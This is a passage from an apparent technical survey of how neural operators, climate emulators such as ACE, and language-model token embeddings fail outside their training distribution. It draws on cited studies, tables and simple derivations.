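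Xie and Luo (2026), in *Frequency Bias and OOD Generalization in Neural Operators*, trained a Fourier neural operator (FNO) and a DeepONet to predict how a wave moves along a line through a non-uniform material, given the wave's starting shape and its speed at each point. The FNO was more accurate on inputs like those in training. When the starting shapes contained higher frequencies than in training, the FNO's error rose sharply, while the DeepONet's started higher but rose more gently. Changing the roughness of the wave-speed profile had little effect on either model.

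The Fourier neural operator's errors on the new frequencies spread across a range of middle and high frequencies in the output. A formula that treats each wave separately can't describe this spread.

When Xie and Luo raised the number of Fourier modes in the FNO from 8 to 16 to 32, its error on unfamiliar frequencies increased, while its error on familiar inputs stayed fairly stable. They suggest that the training data do not constrain the extra high-frequency weights. These weights would then resemble the leftover initial weights that Melamed and colleagues analysed, although Xie and Luo did not check whether the weights had stayed near their starting values.

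If the true operator is linear, there is a way to avoid asking the network to generalise to new functions at all. Quackenbush and Atzberger train a neural operator only on narrow bumps centred at different points. They approximate a new input as a sum of bumps with coefficients αᵢ, and add up the network's responses with the same coefficients. The error is then at most

C₁ε + δ Σᵢ|αᵢ|,

where ε is the error in approximating the input, δ is the network's largest error on a single bump, and C₁ depends on the true operator. This works because narrow bumps contain a wide range of frequencies, and linearity supplies the response to their combinations.

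The choice of bump still matters. Wide, smooth bumps at neighbouring points are nearly identical, so representing their small difference can require large coefficients of opposite sign, which multiply δ. The same problem arises when two inputs almost always vary together. Quackenbush and Atzberger found in experiments that Gaussian bumps led to severe numerical ill-conditioning and that two less smooth families were more stable.

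### Neural operators outside their training range

Neural operators can also fail along directions in which the training data did vary, if the test inputs go far enough. Jha (2025), in *From Theory to Application*, tested a DeepONet, an FNO and a PCANet, which compresses the input and output functions to their leading principal components and learns a map between the two. Each had between 180,000 and 195,000 parameters. The input was a material property at every point, generated as

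m = α exp(w) + β,

where w is a smooth random function. For the Poisson problem m is the diffusivity, which measures how easily heat flows, and for two elasticity problems it is the stiffness. The hyperelasticity problem is the nonlinear counterpart of the linear one. Jha kept the distribution of w the same and changed only α and β.

| Problem | α, β in training | α, β in nearer test | α, β in farther test | Error in distribution | Error in nearer test | Error in farther test |
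|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0.6–1.3% | 14–34% | 136–203% |
| Linear elasticity | 100, 1000 | 100, 1500 | 1000, 1000 | 0.01–0.03% | 18–25% | 66–96% |
| Hyperelasticity | 100, 1000 | 100, 1500 | 1000, 1000 | 0.01–0.03% | 13–14% | 53–69% |

The ranges cover the three networks. Changing β shifts every input by the same amount along the direction of a uniform material. Changing α multiplies the standard deviation by the same factor in every direction and leaves the principal directions unchanged. Neither change introduces an unseen direction, so the failures come from values outside the training range.

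Much of the Poisson error may arise because the networks do not lower their output enough when the diffusivity rises. Where w = 0, the diffusivity is 1 in training and 3 in the farther test. With a fixed source and zero temperature at the boundary, tripling the diffusivity everywhere divides the true temperature by three. A network that still returned its usual training output would therefore have an error of 200%. The measured errors were 187% for the DeepONet and 203% for the PCANet.

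In-distribution accuracy was a poor predictor of these failures. On linear elasticity, PCANet's in-distribution error was about a quarter of DeepONet's, yet their errors in the farther test were almost equal, at 66% and 67%. The FNO was slightly more accurate than DeepONet in distribution but much less accurate in the farther test, with an error of 96%.

*Diagnosing Failure Modes of Neural Operators Across Diverse PDE Families* (Shikhman, 2026) reached a similar conclusion in a larger comparison of 750 trained networks, 50 for each combination of three designs and five equations. The Fourier neural operator had the lowest in-distribution error on all five equations. On the Poisson equation, however, it was the least robust to small input perturbations and to changes of grid resolution, while a convolutional neural operator had the highest in-distribution error and was the most stable.

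Shikhman measured robustness as the worst error under a shift divided by the model's ordinary error, which favours inaccurate models. A model whose error grows from 1% to 10% scores 10, and one whose error stays at 20% scores 1, even though the first is more accurate throughout. The ranking of the designs also changed between equations. For an equation used to price financial options, DeepONet performed best on new kinds of option contract, and the convolutional design failed badly.

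All three designs deteriorated when they predicted fluid flow over many steps, with each output serving as the next input. Suppose that a network's error on a single step is at most ε and that it never enlarges the difference between two inputs by more than a factor L. Shikhman proves that the error after m steps is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(m−1)).

With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, this limit is 0.01 for L = 0.9, 0.1 for L = 1 and 138 for L = 1.1. L must account for how the network responds to changes along the directions in which its own errors accumulate. Real states may hardly vary along those directions, and the training data then do little to constrain L.

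### Extrapolation across phase transitions

In a phase transition, a system's behaviour changes abruptly when a quantity such as temperature crosses a critical value. For example, a magnet loses its magnetism when heated past a certain temperature. In *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*, Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (2026) trained models on data from one side of a transition and tested them on data from the other.

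It may seem impossible to predict a phase that never occurred in the training data, but the underlying physical quantity can change smoothly even where the behaviour does not. For a simple magnet, the free energy at temperature T and magnetisation m has roughly the form

F = a(T − T_c)m² + bm⁴,

with a and b positive. The system settles where F is lowest. Above the critical temperature T_c that point is m = 0, and below it there are two such points, at m² = a(T_c − T)/(2b). Measurements of F taken entirely above T_c are enough to determine a, b and T_c, and hence the magnetised phase, provided that the model assumes a polynomial of this kind.

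Wei and colleagues compared polynomial regression, two kernel methods (one of them a Gaussian process) and an ordinary fully connected network on five systems. They chose all settings using only the training side. The table shows the squared error on the unseen side divided by the variance of the true values there, so a model that always predicted their average would score 1.

| System | Polynomial | Gaussian process | Network | Error in critical point, polynomial | Error in critical point, network |
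|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet | 0.048 | 0.033 | 0.20 | 4.7% | 15.7% |
| Mixture of two substances | 0.0014 | 0.00000009 | 0.32 | 3.7% | 34.2% |
| Electron coupled to lattice vibrations | 0.0033 | 0.0016 | 0.30 | 0.7% | 14.9% |
| Fluid heated from below | 0.032 | 0.052 | 0.018 | 5.0% | 10.8% |
| Superconductor (laboratory data) | 0.038 | 0.0083 | 0.11 | – | – |

In every case, the network closely fitted the phase it was trained on but missed the structure of the unseen phase. For the magnet and the mixture, it did not produce the two low points in the free energy. Four other designs, two built from sine waves and two that incorporated physical knowledge, also failed.

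The heated fluid is a partial exception. On the unseen side, the fluid is still and its temperature profile is the same however strongly it is heated. The network's output levelled off outside the training range, which happened to be nearly right, so the network had the lowest error of any method. But it located the start of convection much less accurately than the polynomial and kernel methods did.

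Wei and colleagues attribute the failures to the way networks' outputs become linear or constant far from the training data, which Xu and colleagues and Rocha and colleagues also found. Polynomials succeeded here because a low-degree polynomial is a good description of these systems, each of which had only two input variables. The result is not evidence that polynomials extrapolate better in general.

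They also derived a limit on the error for models that are linear in a fixed list of features φ. Let B be the average of φφᵀ over the training region and A the same average over the test region. If the model's error is a combination of the features, then its mean squared error in the test region is at most

max over w of (wᵀAw)/(wᵀBw)

times its mean squared error in training. This maximum plays the part of the ratio of test variance to training variance in the linear theory. One can compute it before anyone has measured a single output on the far side of the transition. In the experiments it stayed above the observed ratio of errors for all five systems, although only the magnet's free energy is exactly a combination of the features.

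B is nearly singular in practice, so Wei and colleagues add a small constant to its diagonal to keep the computation stable. This lowers the computed maximum, especially in the case that matters most, when the worst combination of features has almost no variance in training. The theorem covers only the exact maximum.

### Impulse responses in a small random system

Many physical systems evolve continually under random influences, and a researcher may want to know how their average behaviour would respond to a small push. Falasca (2026), in *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators*, proposes testing emulators on the *impulse response operator*. To measure it, one starts two groups of simulations from the same states, adds a small δⱼ to variable xⱼ in one group, and compares the averages at each later time t:

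R_kj(t) = [⟨A(x_k(t))⟩_perturbed − ⟨A(x_k(t))⟩_unperturbed]/δⱼ.

The brackets denote averages over the group. Setting A to x_k gives the response of the mean, and setting A to the squared distance of x_k from its mean gives the response of the variance. Falasca used 100,000 or a million pairs of simulations and set δⱼ to one hundredth of the standard deviation of xⱼ.

There are infinitely many ways to force a system, and no one can test them all. But if a forcing fⱼ(t) is small, the change in ⟨A(x_k(t))⟩ is approximately

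Σⱼ ∫₀ᵗ R_kj(τ) fⱼ(t − τ) dτ.

An emulator with the right impulse responses will therefore respond correctly to any small forcing. The same test works for emulators with built-in physical constraints. Falasca also applies it to a model of sea surface temperature.

The first test system had three variables:

dx₁ = (−2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂)dt
dx₂ = (−x₁ − x₁² − 0.6x₂)dt + 1.2 dW₂
dx₃ = (−x₁ − 0.4x₃)dt + 0.8 dW₃.

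The terms dW₂ and dW₃ are independent random kicks. The products x₁x₂ and x₁² imitate how motions at different scales exchange energy in the atmosphere and ocean. Falasca simulated ten million time steps and trained two emulators on all three variables, one linear and one that added a neural network to the linear terms.

After a push to x₁, the neural emulator closely matched the true response of the mean in all three variables and came close to the true response of the variance. It also responded accurately when Falasca applied a slowly growing force to x₁. The linear emulator only roughly reproduced the response of the mean, and its variance did not change, because a push in a linear model with constant noise moves every member of the group by the same amount.

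This success fits the coverage explanation. The random kicks and the couplings kept all three variables moving, and the test perturbation was a hundred times smaller than the usual variation of the variable it changed. The training series was also practically infinite.

### Hidden variables

Falasca then made x₂ and x₃ about a hundred times faster than x₁ and gave the emulator only the record of x₁. The first equation became

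dx₁ = (−2x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 0.1x₃ + x₁x₂)dt.

The emulator now had to represent the effects of x₂ and x₃ as random noise. Falasca tried noise of constant strength and noise whose strength depended on x₁, with the same network for the non-random part.

| Training data and noise | Long-run distribution of x₁ | Response of the mean | Response of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, constant noise | Inaccurate | Fades too slowly | Almost none |
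| Every step, noise depending on x₁ | Accurate | Fades too slowly | Roughly right, fades too slowly |
| Averages of ten steps, noise depending on x₁ | Accurate | – | Close to the truth |

The hidden variable x₂ enters the equation as (0.2 + x₁)x₂, so its fluctuations push x₁ harder when x₁ is large. A model with constant noise can't reproduce this. Constant and state-dependent noise gave similar mean responses, so the mean alone would not have revealed the fault.

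The slow fading instead occurs because the emulator receives only the present value of x₁, while the past values of x₁ contain information about the current values of x₂ and x₃. Averaging the record over ten steps smoothed out much of the fast variation and reduced the problem. The emulator in the second row of the table matched the long-run distribution of x₁ but still got the responses wrong, so ordinary tests can miss such errors.

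None of these repairs would work for every choice of variable. Falasca argues that x₁ is the only one of the three that an emulator could model alone and still get both the distribution and the responses right. x₂ and x₃ change so quickly that their combined effect on x₁ resembles noise, but x₁ changes too slowly to act as noise on either of them.

Missing variables are thus a separate cause of failure from low variance. The record of x₁ covered the tested values thoroughly, so a longer record would not have helped. An impulse changes x₁ but not x₂ or x₃, and a model that receives only x₁ cannot distinguish the resulting state from one in which all three changed together.

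## Climate emulators asked about conditions that history did not separate

Falasca could check an emulator of three variables by changing one of them and running the true equations again, but nobody can rerun the Earth's climate with one condition changed. Climate scientists make the change in a physics-based model, which can take weeks or months to simulate a few thousand years. An emulator can simulate the same period in days, but its training data often follow the historical record, in which some conditions always changed together and others hardly changed.

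### What ACE takes in and predicts

The Ai2 Climate Emulator (ACE), from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, is a network that predicts how the global atmosphere changes over short time steps. *ACE2* (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, 2024) describes its second version, which has 450 million parameters and takes six-hour steps. It represents the atmosphere as eight layers on a one-degree grid. Its inputs include the temperature, moisture and wind in each layer, and several conditions near the ground. It also receives conditions that it does not predict, including sea surface temperature, sea ice, incoming sunlight and the average concentration of carbon dioxide. The inputs at each step total nearly three million numbers.

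ACE2 outputs the state of the atmosphere six hours later and quantities such as rainfall and the radiation leaving the top of the atmosphere. The predicted state becomes the input to the next step, while the external conditions follow a schedule the user chooses. ACE2 can simulate about 1,500 years in a day.

The versions of ACE differ mainly in their training data. Several use ERA5, a reanalysis, which is a complete record of past weather that combines observations with a weather model.

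| Version | Training data | Carbon dioxide as an input |
|---|---|---|
| ACE-FV3 | 100 years from a weather model, with the same yearly cycle of sea surface temperature throughout | No |
| ACE-EAM | 42 years from a climate model, with the same yearly cycle throughout | No |
| ACE2-ERA5 | ERA5 from 1940 to 2022, except for some held-out years | Yes |
| ACE2-SHiELD | Simulations of roughly the same period by SHiELD, a physics-based atmosphere model | Yes |
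| ACE2-EAMv3 | A simulation of 1970 to 2020 by EAMv3, another such model | Constant |
| ACE2-SOM | SHiELD simulations with one, two and four times the recent concentration of carbon dioxide | Yes |
| ACE2.1-ERA5 | ERA5 from 1979 to 2008 | No |
| ACE2.5-ERA5 | ERA5 | Yes |

### Why climate questions require changing one input alone

The Earth warms when it absorbs more energy from the Sun than it sends back to space. Climate scientists split this imbalance N into two parts,

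N = F + R.

F is the forcing, such as the extra energy that added carbon dioxide traps, and R is the change in radiation caused by surface warming. A warmer planet loses more energy to space, so R becomes more negative until it cancels F and the warming stops. How much the Earth warms therefore depends on how strongly R responds to temperature.

Satellites measure N but cannot separate it into F and R. One way to find R is to change the surface temperature in a model while holding carbon dioxide and everything else fixed, so that F is zero. R also depends on the pattern of warming, because warming one part of the ocean can increase R while warming another decreases it.

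### Warming the ocean one patch at a time

Van Loon, Rugenstein and Barnes (2025), in *Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns*, ran this experiment with three versions of ACE. They covered the globe with 109 overlapping patches. In each simulation, they changed the sea surface temperature by 2 K at the centre of one patch, with the change fading to zero towards the edges, and kept the usual yearly cycle everywhere else. They ran each patch for 12 years with warming and 12 years with cooling, a total of 2,616 simulated years per version. They then compared the last ten years of each run with an unperturbed run to calculate a sensitivity Gⱼ for every ocean grid point j.

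If the responses add up, these sensitivities predict the effect of any pattern of temperature changes Tⱼ:

R ≈ Σⱼ aⱼ Gⱼ Tⱼ,

where aⱼ is the grid point's share of the ice-free ocean. Van Loon and colleagues used this formula to estimate R from the observed sea surface temperatures of 1870 to 2020.

We can use physics to work out roughly what the map of sensitivities should look like. Warming the cool waters off South America thins the low clouds above them, so the Earth reflects less sunlight and R rises. Warming the western tropical Pacific heats the upper air over a much larger area. This makes the air above the cool eastern waters more stable, which favours low clouds there, so R falls.

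| Version | Map of sensitivities | Estimate of R over the historical period |
|---|---|---|
| ACE-EAM | Roughly as expected | Only a slight fall, in the last two decades |
| ACE-FV3 | Noisy, with the wrong sign in some regions | Unrealistic swings from decade to decade |
| ACE2-ERA5 | Plausible, with weaker local responses than in physics-based models | No sign of the expected fall |

ACE-FV3's failure is unsurprising given its training data. Every year had the same sequence of sea surface temperatures, so no patch ever warmed while the rest of the ocean followed its usual cycle. Watt-Meyer and colleagues found related faults when they gave this first version of ACE the historical sea surface temperatures. It missed the long-term rise in atmospheric moisture, and its rainfall responded too weakly to El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific. ACE2 did much better on both. Its training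 data included these changes, but the network was also larger and had a different training loss.

The seasons provided some variance in the training data for ACE-FV3 and ACE-EAM, but the temperatures at different grid points varied together. If the temperature at every point followed a sine wave with a period of one year, the whole map would vary along only two principal directions, even if the waves differed in height and timing, because every such wave is a combination of the same sine and cosine. Real seasons are less regular, but warming a single patch still moves the map mostly along directions in which the seasons cause little variation.

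In much of the tropics, the seasonal temperature range is also too small. Van Loon and colleagues show large regions where the warmest and coldest temperatures of the year differ by less than 2 K. At the centre of a patch there, 2 K of warming raises the temperature above every training value at all times of year.

ACE-EAM's result is harder to explain, because its map was roughly right even though its training data had the same limitation. The amount of data does not explain the difference, since ACE-FV3 had more than twice as many years. Van Loon and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the physics-based models that generated the data. The developers of EAM tuned it to keep the Earth's energy budget close to balance, while the weather model behind ACE-FV3 has no such tuning. The architecture may also help, although the experiment did not test this. ACE is a Fourier neural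 operator adapted to the sphere, and its filters act the same way across the globe, so a relationship learned from warm water in one place and season may carry over to others.

Even the maps that look right may be wrong, because the true map is unknown. Van Loon and colleagues compared them with the average of five physics-based models, and those models disagree about the sign of the response in some regions.

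ACE2-ERA5 was trained on real year-to-year changes in the ocean, but its sensitivities did not produce the expected fall in R as the world warmed. Lack of coverage in the training data may be only part of the reason. ERA5 does not take in satellite measurements of radiation at the top of the atmosphere, and its trend in the energy imbalance is wrong. ACE2-ERA5 also failed to reproduce ERA5's yearly radiation in an ordinary historical run, even for the years it was trained on.

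The estimate also depends on whether the patches are warmed or cooled. Using only patches warmed by 4 K gave ACE2-ERA5 a more realistic trend. With the physics-based models, warm patches alone mostly gave a fall in R and cool patches alone mostly gave a rise, so assuming that responses are linear introduces error.

### The same test with a known answer

In *Applying the ACE2 Emulator to SST Green's Functions*, Wu, Rebassoo and colleagues (2025) removed much of this uncertainty by running the patch experiment in both an emulator and the model it emulates. They trained ACE2 on a simulation of 1970 to 2020 by EAMv3, then warmed and cooled the same 109 patches in both models. Carbon dioxide stayed at its 2010 level in training and testing, so it could not confound the result. The full set of simulations took 2.3 days with the emulator and would take 331 days with EAMv3 if run one after another.

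The emulator reproduced the regional pattern of radiation changes well for three patches examined closely. The global average is a harder test because large regional gains and losses nearly cancel. For each of these patches, the global change was less than 0.5 watts per square metre, only a few per cent of the largest regional changes. For one patch, in the western tropical Pacific, the emulator's estimate of the global change was 0.4 watts per square metre too low, an error clearly larger than the noise.

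Natural variability limits how precisely anyone can compare the two maps. Global radiation varies by about 0.2 watts per square metre from year to year, while warming a patch by 2 K at its centre raises the average temperature of the ice-free ocean by only about 0.016 K. The sensitivity is the change in radiation divided by this small change in temperature, so a little noise in radiation becomes a large error. After averaging over ten years and combining the warm and cool runs, Wu and colleagues estimate that noise alone would make the maps differ by about 4 watts per square metre per kelvin, and they treated differences above 8 as real.

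Many patches in the tropics and subtropics exceeded that threshold, with the largest errors in the eastern tropical Pacific just north of the equator. The correlation between the two maps was 0.53. Noise would keep even a perfect emulator's correlation below 1, but it cannot account for the errors above the threshold.

Wu and colleagues suspect that 51 years of ocean temperatures contain too few different patterns to determine the response to every patch. Their explanation agrees with the theory of low-variance directions, but they did not measure how much the training data varied along each patch or check whether the errors were largest where it varied least. They propose training on a longer simulation or on the patch runs, though the patch runs might require as much simulation as the emulator was meant to save.

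Despite these errors, the emulator's sensitivities reproduced the downward trend in radiation from 1970 to 2020. This is possible because the formula for R multiplies the sensitivities by the temperature changes that occurred, so errors in the map have no effect if they cancel over those historical patterns. The training data also contain the most evidence about these patterns. A good historical reconstruction is therefore weak evidence about the response to a patch that warms alone. The reconstruction also varied too little from year to year, with a standard deviation of 0.32 watts per square metre compared with 0.50 in the emulator's own historical run.

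### Sea surface temperature and carbon dioxide

Carbon dioxide stayed constant in the patch experiments, but in the historical record it rose as the oceans warmed. A model can therefore reproduce past warming by responding to carbon dioxide, to ocean temperature, or to a mixture of both, as with a and b in the earlier example.

Ocean warming and rising carbon dioxide have physically different effects. Air near the sea surface stays close to the temperature of the water, and a warmer ocean heats the land because the air that flows from it is warmer and moister. If the oceans warmed as they did but carbon dioxide stayed constant, the land should therefore still warm. Most of the observed cooling in the stratosphere, a layer high above the weather, should disappear, because rising carbon dioxide is its main cause.

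Researchers tested this by giving emulators the historical ocean temperatures and a fixed concentration of carbon dioxide.

| Study | Version | Carbon dioxide fixed at | Warming near the surface | Cooling of the stratosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watt-Meyer and colleagues | ACE2-SHiELD | 1940 level | Largely lost, mainly over land at high latitudes | Disappears, as expected |
| Clark and colleagues | ACE2-SHiELD | 1979 level | Only about 0.3 K from 1980 to 2020 | Disappears, as expected |
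| McGibbon and colleagues | ACE2.5-ERA5 | 1940 level | About half of ERA5's trend from 1980 to 2019 | Disappears, as expected |

For the second test, Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, also ran SHiELD with carbon dioxide fixed to check the emulator's results. The emulator warmed less than SHiELD near the surface but matched its nearly constant stratospheric temperature.

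The third test shows that current versions still have the problem. McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5*, found that their model tracked global temperature from 1940 to 2020 with an error of 0.05 K when given the true carbon dioxide record. They describe its use of carbon dioxide as a "shortcut" and call this a known failure of training on ERA5 alone.

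The network must have separated the two inputs better in the stratosphere than at the surface. The equal split that gradient descent finds in the linear example would explain the halved surface trend, but it would also have left half of the stratospheric cooling in place, and that cooling disappeared. None of these studies explains why the separation was better in the stratosphere.

Removing carbon dioxide from the inputs can produce the opposite mistake. Watt-Meyer and colleagues trained a version of ACE2-SHiELD without it, and the simulated stratosphere still cooled over the historical period, though somewhat too little. The model could reproduce the trend only by linking it to other conditions that changed at the same time, such as the warming ocean.

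### Carbon dioxide as a clock

Carbon dioxide can be a problematic input even if the network separates its effect from that of the ocean. Its yearly average rises steadily, so each concentration identifies a date. Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026), in *AIMIP Phase 1*, warn that a model can use the concentration to learn when particular events happened, such as major El Niños, and would then match the historical record partly by memorising it. Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE*, note that sea surface temperature poses a weaker form of the same risk, since its trend is small compared with its seasonal and year-to-year changes.

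Henn and colleagues therefore excluded carbon dioxide from the inputs in AIMIP, a comparison of eight AI models from six groups. Each model had to reproduce the climate of 1979 to 2024 from ocean temperatures, sea ice and the seasonal cycle of sunlight. Without carbon dioxide, ACE2.1-ERA5 underestimated the warming even in its training period. Yermakov and colleagues found the same problem in a newer version of ACE, whose warming trend for 2015 to 2024 was 0.28 K per decade too low, or 0.18 K per decade too low when they hid random inputs during training.

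Several other models captured most of the warming under the same rules, including NeuralGCM, which combines networks with a physics-based solver, and DLESyM, which uses only networks. The ocean and ice data therefore contained enough information for some designs to reproduce the trend. Withholding carbon dioxide kept models from using it as a shortcut, but ACE still did not learn the right response to the ocean.

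### Warming the whole ocean by 4 K

A standard test of climate models raises the sea surface temperature everywhere by 4 K while carbon dioxide follows its historical course. This warming is several times larger than the ocean warming in the historical record, and it comes without a matching rise in carbon dioxide, although the two rose together in the record. In physics-based models, the air over the sea warms about as much as the water, and the land warms more.

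Clark and colleagues show that ACE2-SHiELD predicted colder land and too little warming over the sea. If the model relies on carbon dioxide to set land temperature, that explains part of the failure. It can't explain all of it, because Henn and colleagues found the same failure in models trained without carbon dioxide as an input.

| Model | Air over the ocean | Air over land |
|---|---|---|
| GFDL-CM4 (physics-based) | Warms about as much as the water | Warms more than the ocean |
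| NeuralGCM-HRD, DLESyM | Fairly close to GFDL-CM4 | Fairly close to GFDL-CM4 |
| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | Warms | Warms, but without the extra warming |
| ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3, MD-1.5 | Warms too little | Cools |

The eighth model, NeuralGCM, has the same underlying atmospheric model as NeuralGCM-HRD. The true response is not known for certain, so the comparison relies on the agreement of physics-based models and a well-understood reason for the extra warming of land.

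One possible cause is the way each model fills in sea surface temperature over land. Some designs insert a constant, which stays the same when the ocean warms and so creates an artificial contrast at the coast. But ACE2.1-ERA5 and NeuralGCM-HRD both merge ocean and land values into one map instead, and their results were opposite. Henn and colleagues conclude that the architecture and its sensitivity to large-scale changes must also contribute.

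The models' performance on the historical climate would not have shown how widely they would disagree in this test. Most had smaller average errors against ERA5 than GFDL-CM4 did, partly because they were trained on ERA5 and GFDL-CM4 was not. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) therefore treats good historical performance as necessary but insufficient evidence of a model's credibility.

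### Quadrupling carbon dioxide

*ACE2-SOM* (2024) describes a version of the emulator that couples the atmosphere to a slab ocean, a simple layer of water that warms and cools as heat flows in and out. It was trained on climates that had settled at one, two and four times the recent concentration of carbon dioxide, so the ocean in each was as warm as its carbon dioxide would eventually make it.

The model did well in a settled climate that was not in its training data, with three times the recent carbon dioxide concentration. Its errors in the average climate were 54 to 96% smaller, depending on the variable, than those of a coarser version of the physics-based model. Ocean temperature and carbon dioxide had the same relationship in this climate as in training, so in the linear example it would correspond to a new point on the line a = b.

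The emulator had more difficulty when carbon dioxide rose gradually, by 2% a year. Surface temperature and rainfall still followed SHiELD well, but stratospheric temperature and moisture changed in sudden jumps. *ACE2-SOM* suggests that the jumps arose because the training data contained three separate concentrations. Stratospheric moisture happened to be higher at twice the recent concentration than at one or four times, so the model may have learned to associate ranges of carbon dioxide with particular amounts of moisture.

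In the most severe test, Clark and colleagues abruptly quadrupled carbon dioxide while the ocean was still cold, in 36 simulations of 90 days each. In SHiELD, the lower atmosphere warmed gradually and the stratosphere took about 60 days to cool. In ACE2-SOM, the stratosphere reached its final temperature in less than 15 days, and the lower atmosphere reached the temperature of a settled, much warmer climate in about 90 days, although the ocean had hardly had time to warm. In the training data, this much carbon dioxide always occurred with a hot ocean, and the model produced an atmosphere typical of a hot ocean.

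The error spread to rainfall because ACE2-SOM adjusts its output at each step to balance the total amount of water. As the moisture in the air surged, this correction reduced the rain to compensate, and global rainfall initially fell about ten times as much as in SHiELD.

Clark and colleagues attribute these failures to the correlation between ocean temperature and carbon dioxide in the training data. They greatly reduced the failures by adding simulations in which carbon dioxide varied at random. *Counterfactual Predictions in Scientific Emulators Without Controlled Experiments* (Yao, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as an "unseen combination of inputs" and proposes ReRoute, a method that passes the effect of carbon dioxide through a known physical pathway.

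### Error and measured distribution shift

These tests each examine one or two specific changes. In *No Epoch Like the Present*, Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026) looked for a general relationship between the size of a shift and the error it causes. They created shifts by training on one season and testing on the others, whereas the patch experiments had used the seasons as a source of variance.

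Their data came from ClimSim, a collection of simulated examples for training networks that replace only the small-scale processes in a climate model, such as clouds and convection. They trained seven network designs separately on each of four seasons in each of four regions, with three random seeds, for a total of 336 networks. They then tested each network on the other three seasons, which gave 1,008 results.

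To measure the difference between the inputs X of one season and the inputs Y of another, they used the energy distance,

2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖,

where X′ and Y′ are further independent samples from the same two seasons. It compares the typical distance between seasons with the typical distance within each, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

Some seasons are harder to predict than others, even for a network trained on them. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues therefore divided each network's error by the error of a network of the same design trained on the test season. A ratio of 2 means that training on a different season doubled the error.

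The ratio tended to rise with the energy distance in all the regions, groups of output variables, pairs of seasons and designs. For some outputs, however, a larger shift did not increase the error, apparently because the inputs that mattered for those outputs had not shifted much. In other cases the ratio was below 1, so a network trained on another season did better than one trained on the test season.

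Stanley-Clamp and colleagues examined whether seasonal tests predict failures under climate change. They trained up to 200 small networks to predict monthly rainfall from three variables in ERA5. In three of four regions, the designs that did better when trained on the cool season and tested on the warm one also tended to do better when trained on 1979 to 1988 and tested on 2019 to 2025. The relationship became unreliable where climate change had shifted the data much less than the seasons did.

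The study supports the broad claim that error grows with shift, but it is only indirect evidence about low-variance directions, because the energy distance combines all directions into one number. In the linear example, a long move along the line a = b gives a large energy distance but no error, while a short step off the line gives a small distance and possibly a large error. An emulator could likewise fail when ocean temperature and carbon dioxide stop varying together, even if the energy distance hardly changes.

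## Measurements of rare inputs and of where real shifts lie

Most of the failures described so far come from tests that researchers designed to reveal them. In language models, researchers can count the inputs that training hardly covered, because the possible inputs form a fixed list. For images, they have measured which directions ordinary visual changes follow.

### Tokens as input directions

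A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or single bytes from a fixed vocabulary. The input at each position can be represented as a list with one entry per vocabulary item, where the current token's entry is 1 and all the others are 0, so each token has its own input direction. If a token fills a fraction p of the positions in the training text, the variance of its entry is p(1 − p), which is approximately p for a rare token. A token that fills one position in a million has a standard deviation of about 0.001, so its appearance moves the input about a thousand standard deviations along its direction. If a token never occurs, its entry has zero variance and its direction is unseen.

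The model first replaces each token with its *embedding*, a list of numbers that training adjusts. If a token never appears in the training data, its input embedding receives no gradient. The embedding then keeps its random starting value, like the leftover initial weights in an image classifier, unless weight decay shrinks it.

Vocabularies contain such tokens because developers usually build the vocabulary before they train the model, often from different text. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges a frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. It keeps the intermediate pieces, so GPT-2's vocabulary includes both the username "TheNitromeFan" and the fragment "TheNitrome", which rarely occurs without "Fan" after it.

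### A census of under-trained tokens

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed an automatic search for these tokens that begins by ranking the vocabulary using the model's weights. For the many models that have separate matrices for input embeddings and next-token prediction, the ranking uses the length of the input embedding, which weight decay pushes towards zero if the token never occurs in training.

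Other models use a single matrix for both purposes. Training lowers the predicted probability of absent tokens at every step, which pushes their vectors in a common direction. Land and Bartolo therefore average the vectors of some known unused tokens to obtain a reference u, and rank each token's vector e by its cosine distance from u,

1 − (e·u)/(‖e‖‖u‖).

They then test the 2% of the vocabulary they most suspect of being under-trained, using repetitive prompts that would lead a model to repeat an ordinary token. They count a token as under-trained if the model never gives it a probability of 1% or more.

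OLMo v1.7's training data are public, so the rankings could be checked against actual token counts. The rankings and counts agreed closely over ten orders of magnitude. Testing all 49,575 eligible tokens found 191 under-trained ones, and testing only the top-ranked 2% found 175.

| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens tested | Confirmed under-trained | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 | 0.13% |
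| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 | 0.02% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 | 0.06% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 | 0.31% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 | 1.2% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | 1.6% |

The Qwen figure is probably an underestimate, because 83% of the tested tokens failed and others just below the cut-off would probably have failed too.

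Differences between models with related vocabularies support the coverage explanation. GPT-J uses GPT-2's vocabulary but was trained on different text, and it has three times as many under-trained tokens as GPT-2 XL. One of them is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which was not confirmed as under-trained in GPT-2. GPT-NeoX has a vocabulary of about the same size built from its own training data, and almost all of its tokens are adequately trained.

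When Land and Bartolo put such tokens into prompts, OpenAI's models older than GPT-4o often produced a different string and then could not tell it apart from the one in the prompt. Sometimes their output degenerated into repetition. One rare Chinese character appeared to make GPT-4o end its answer.

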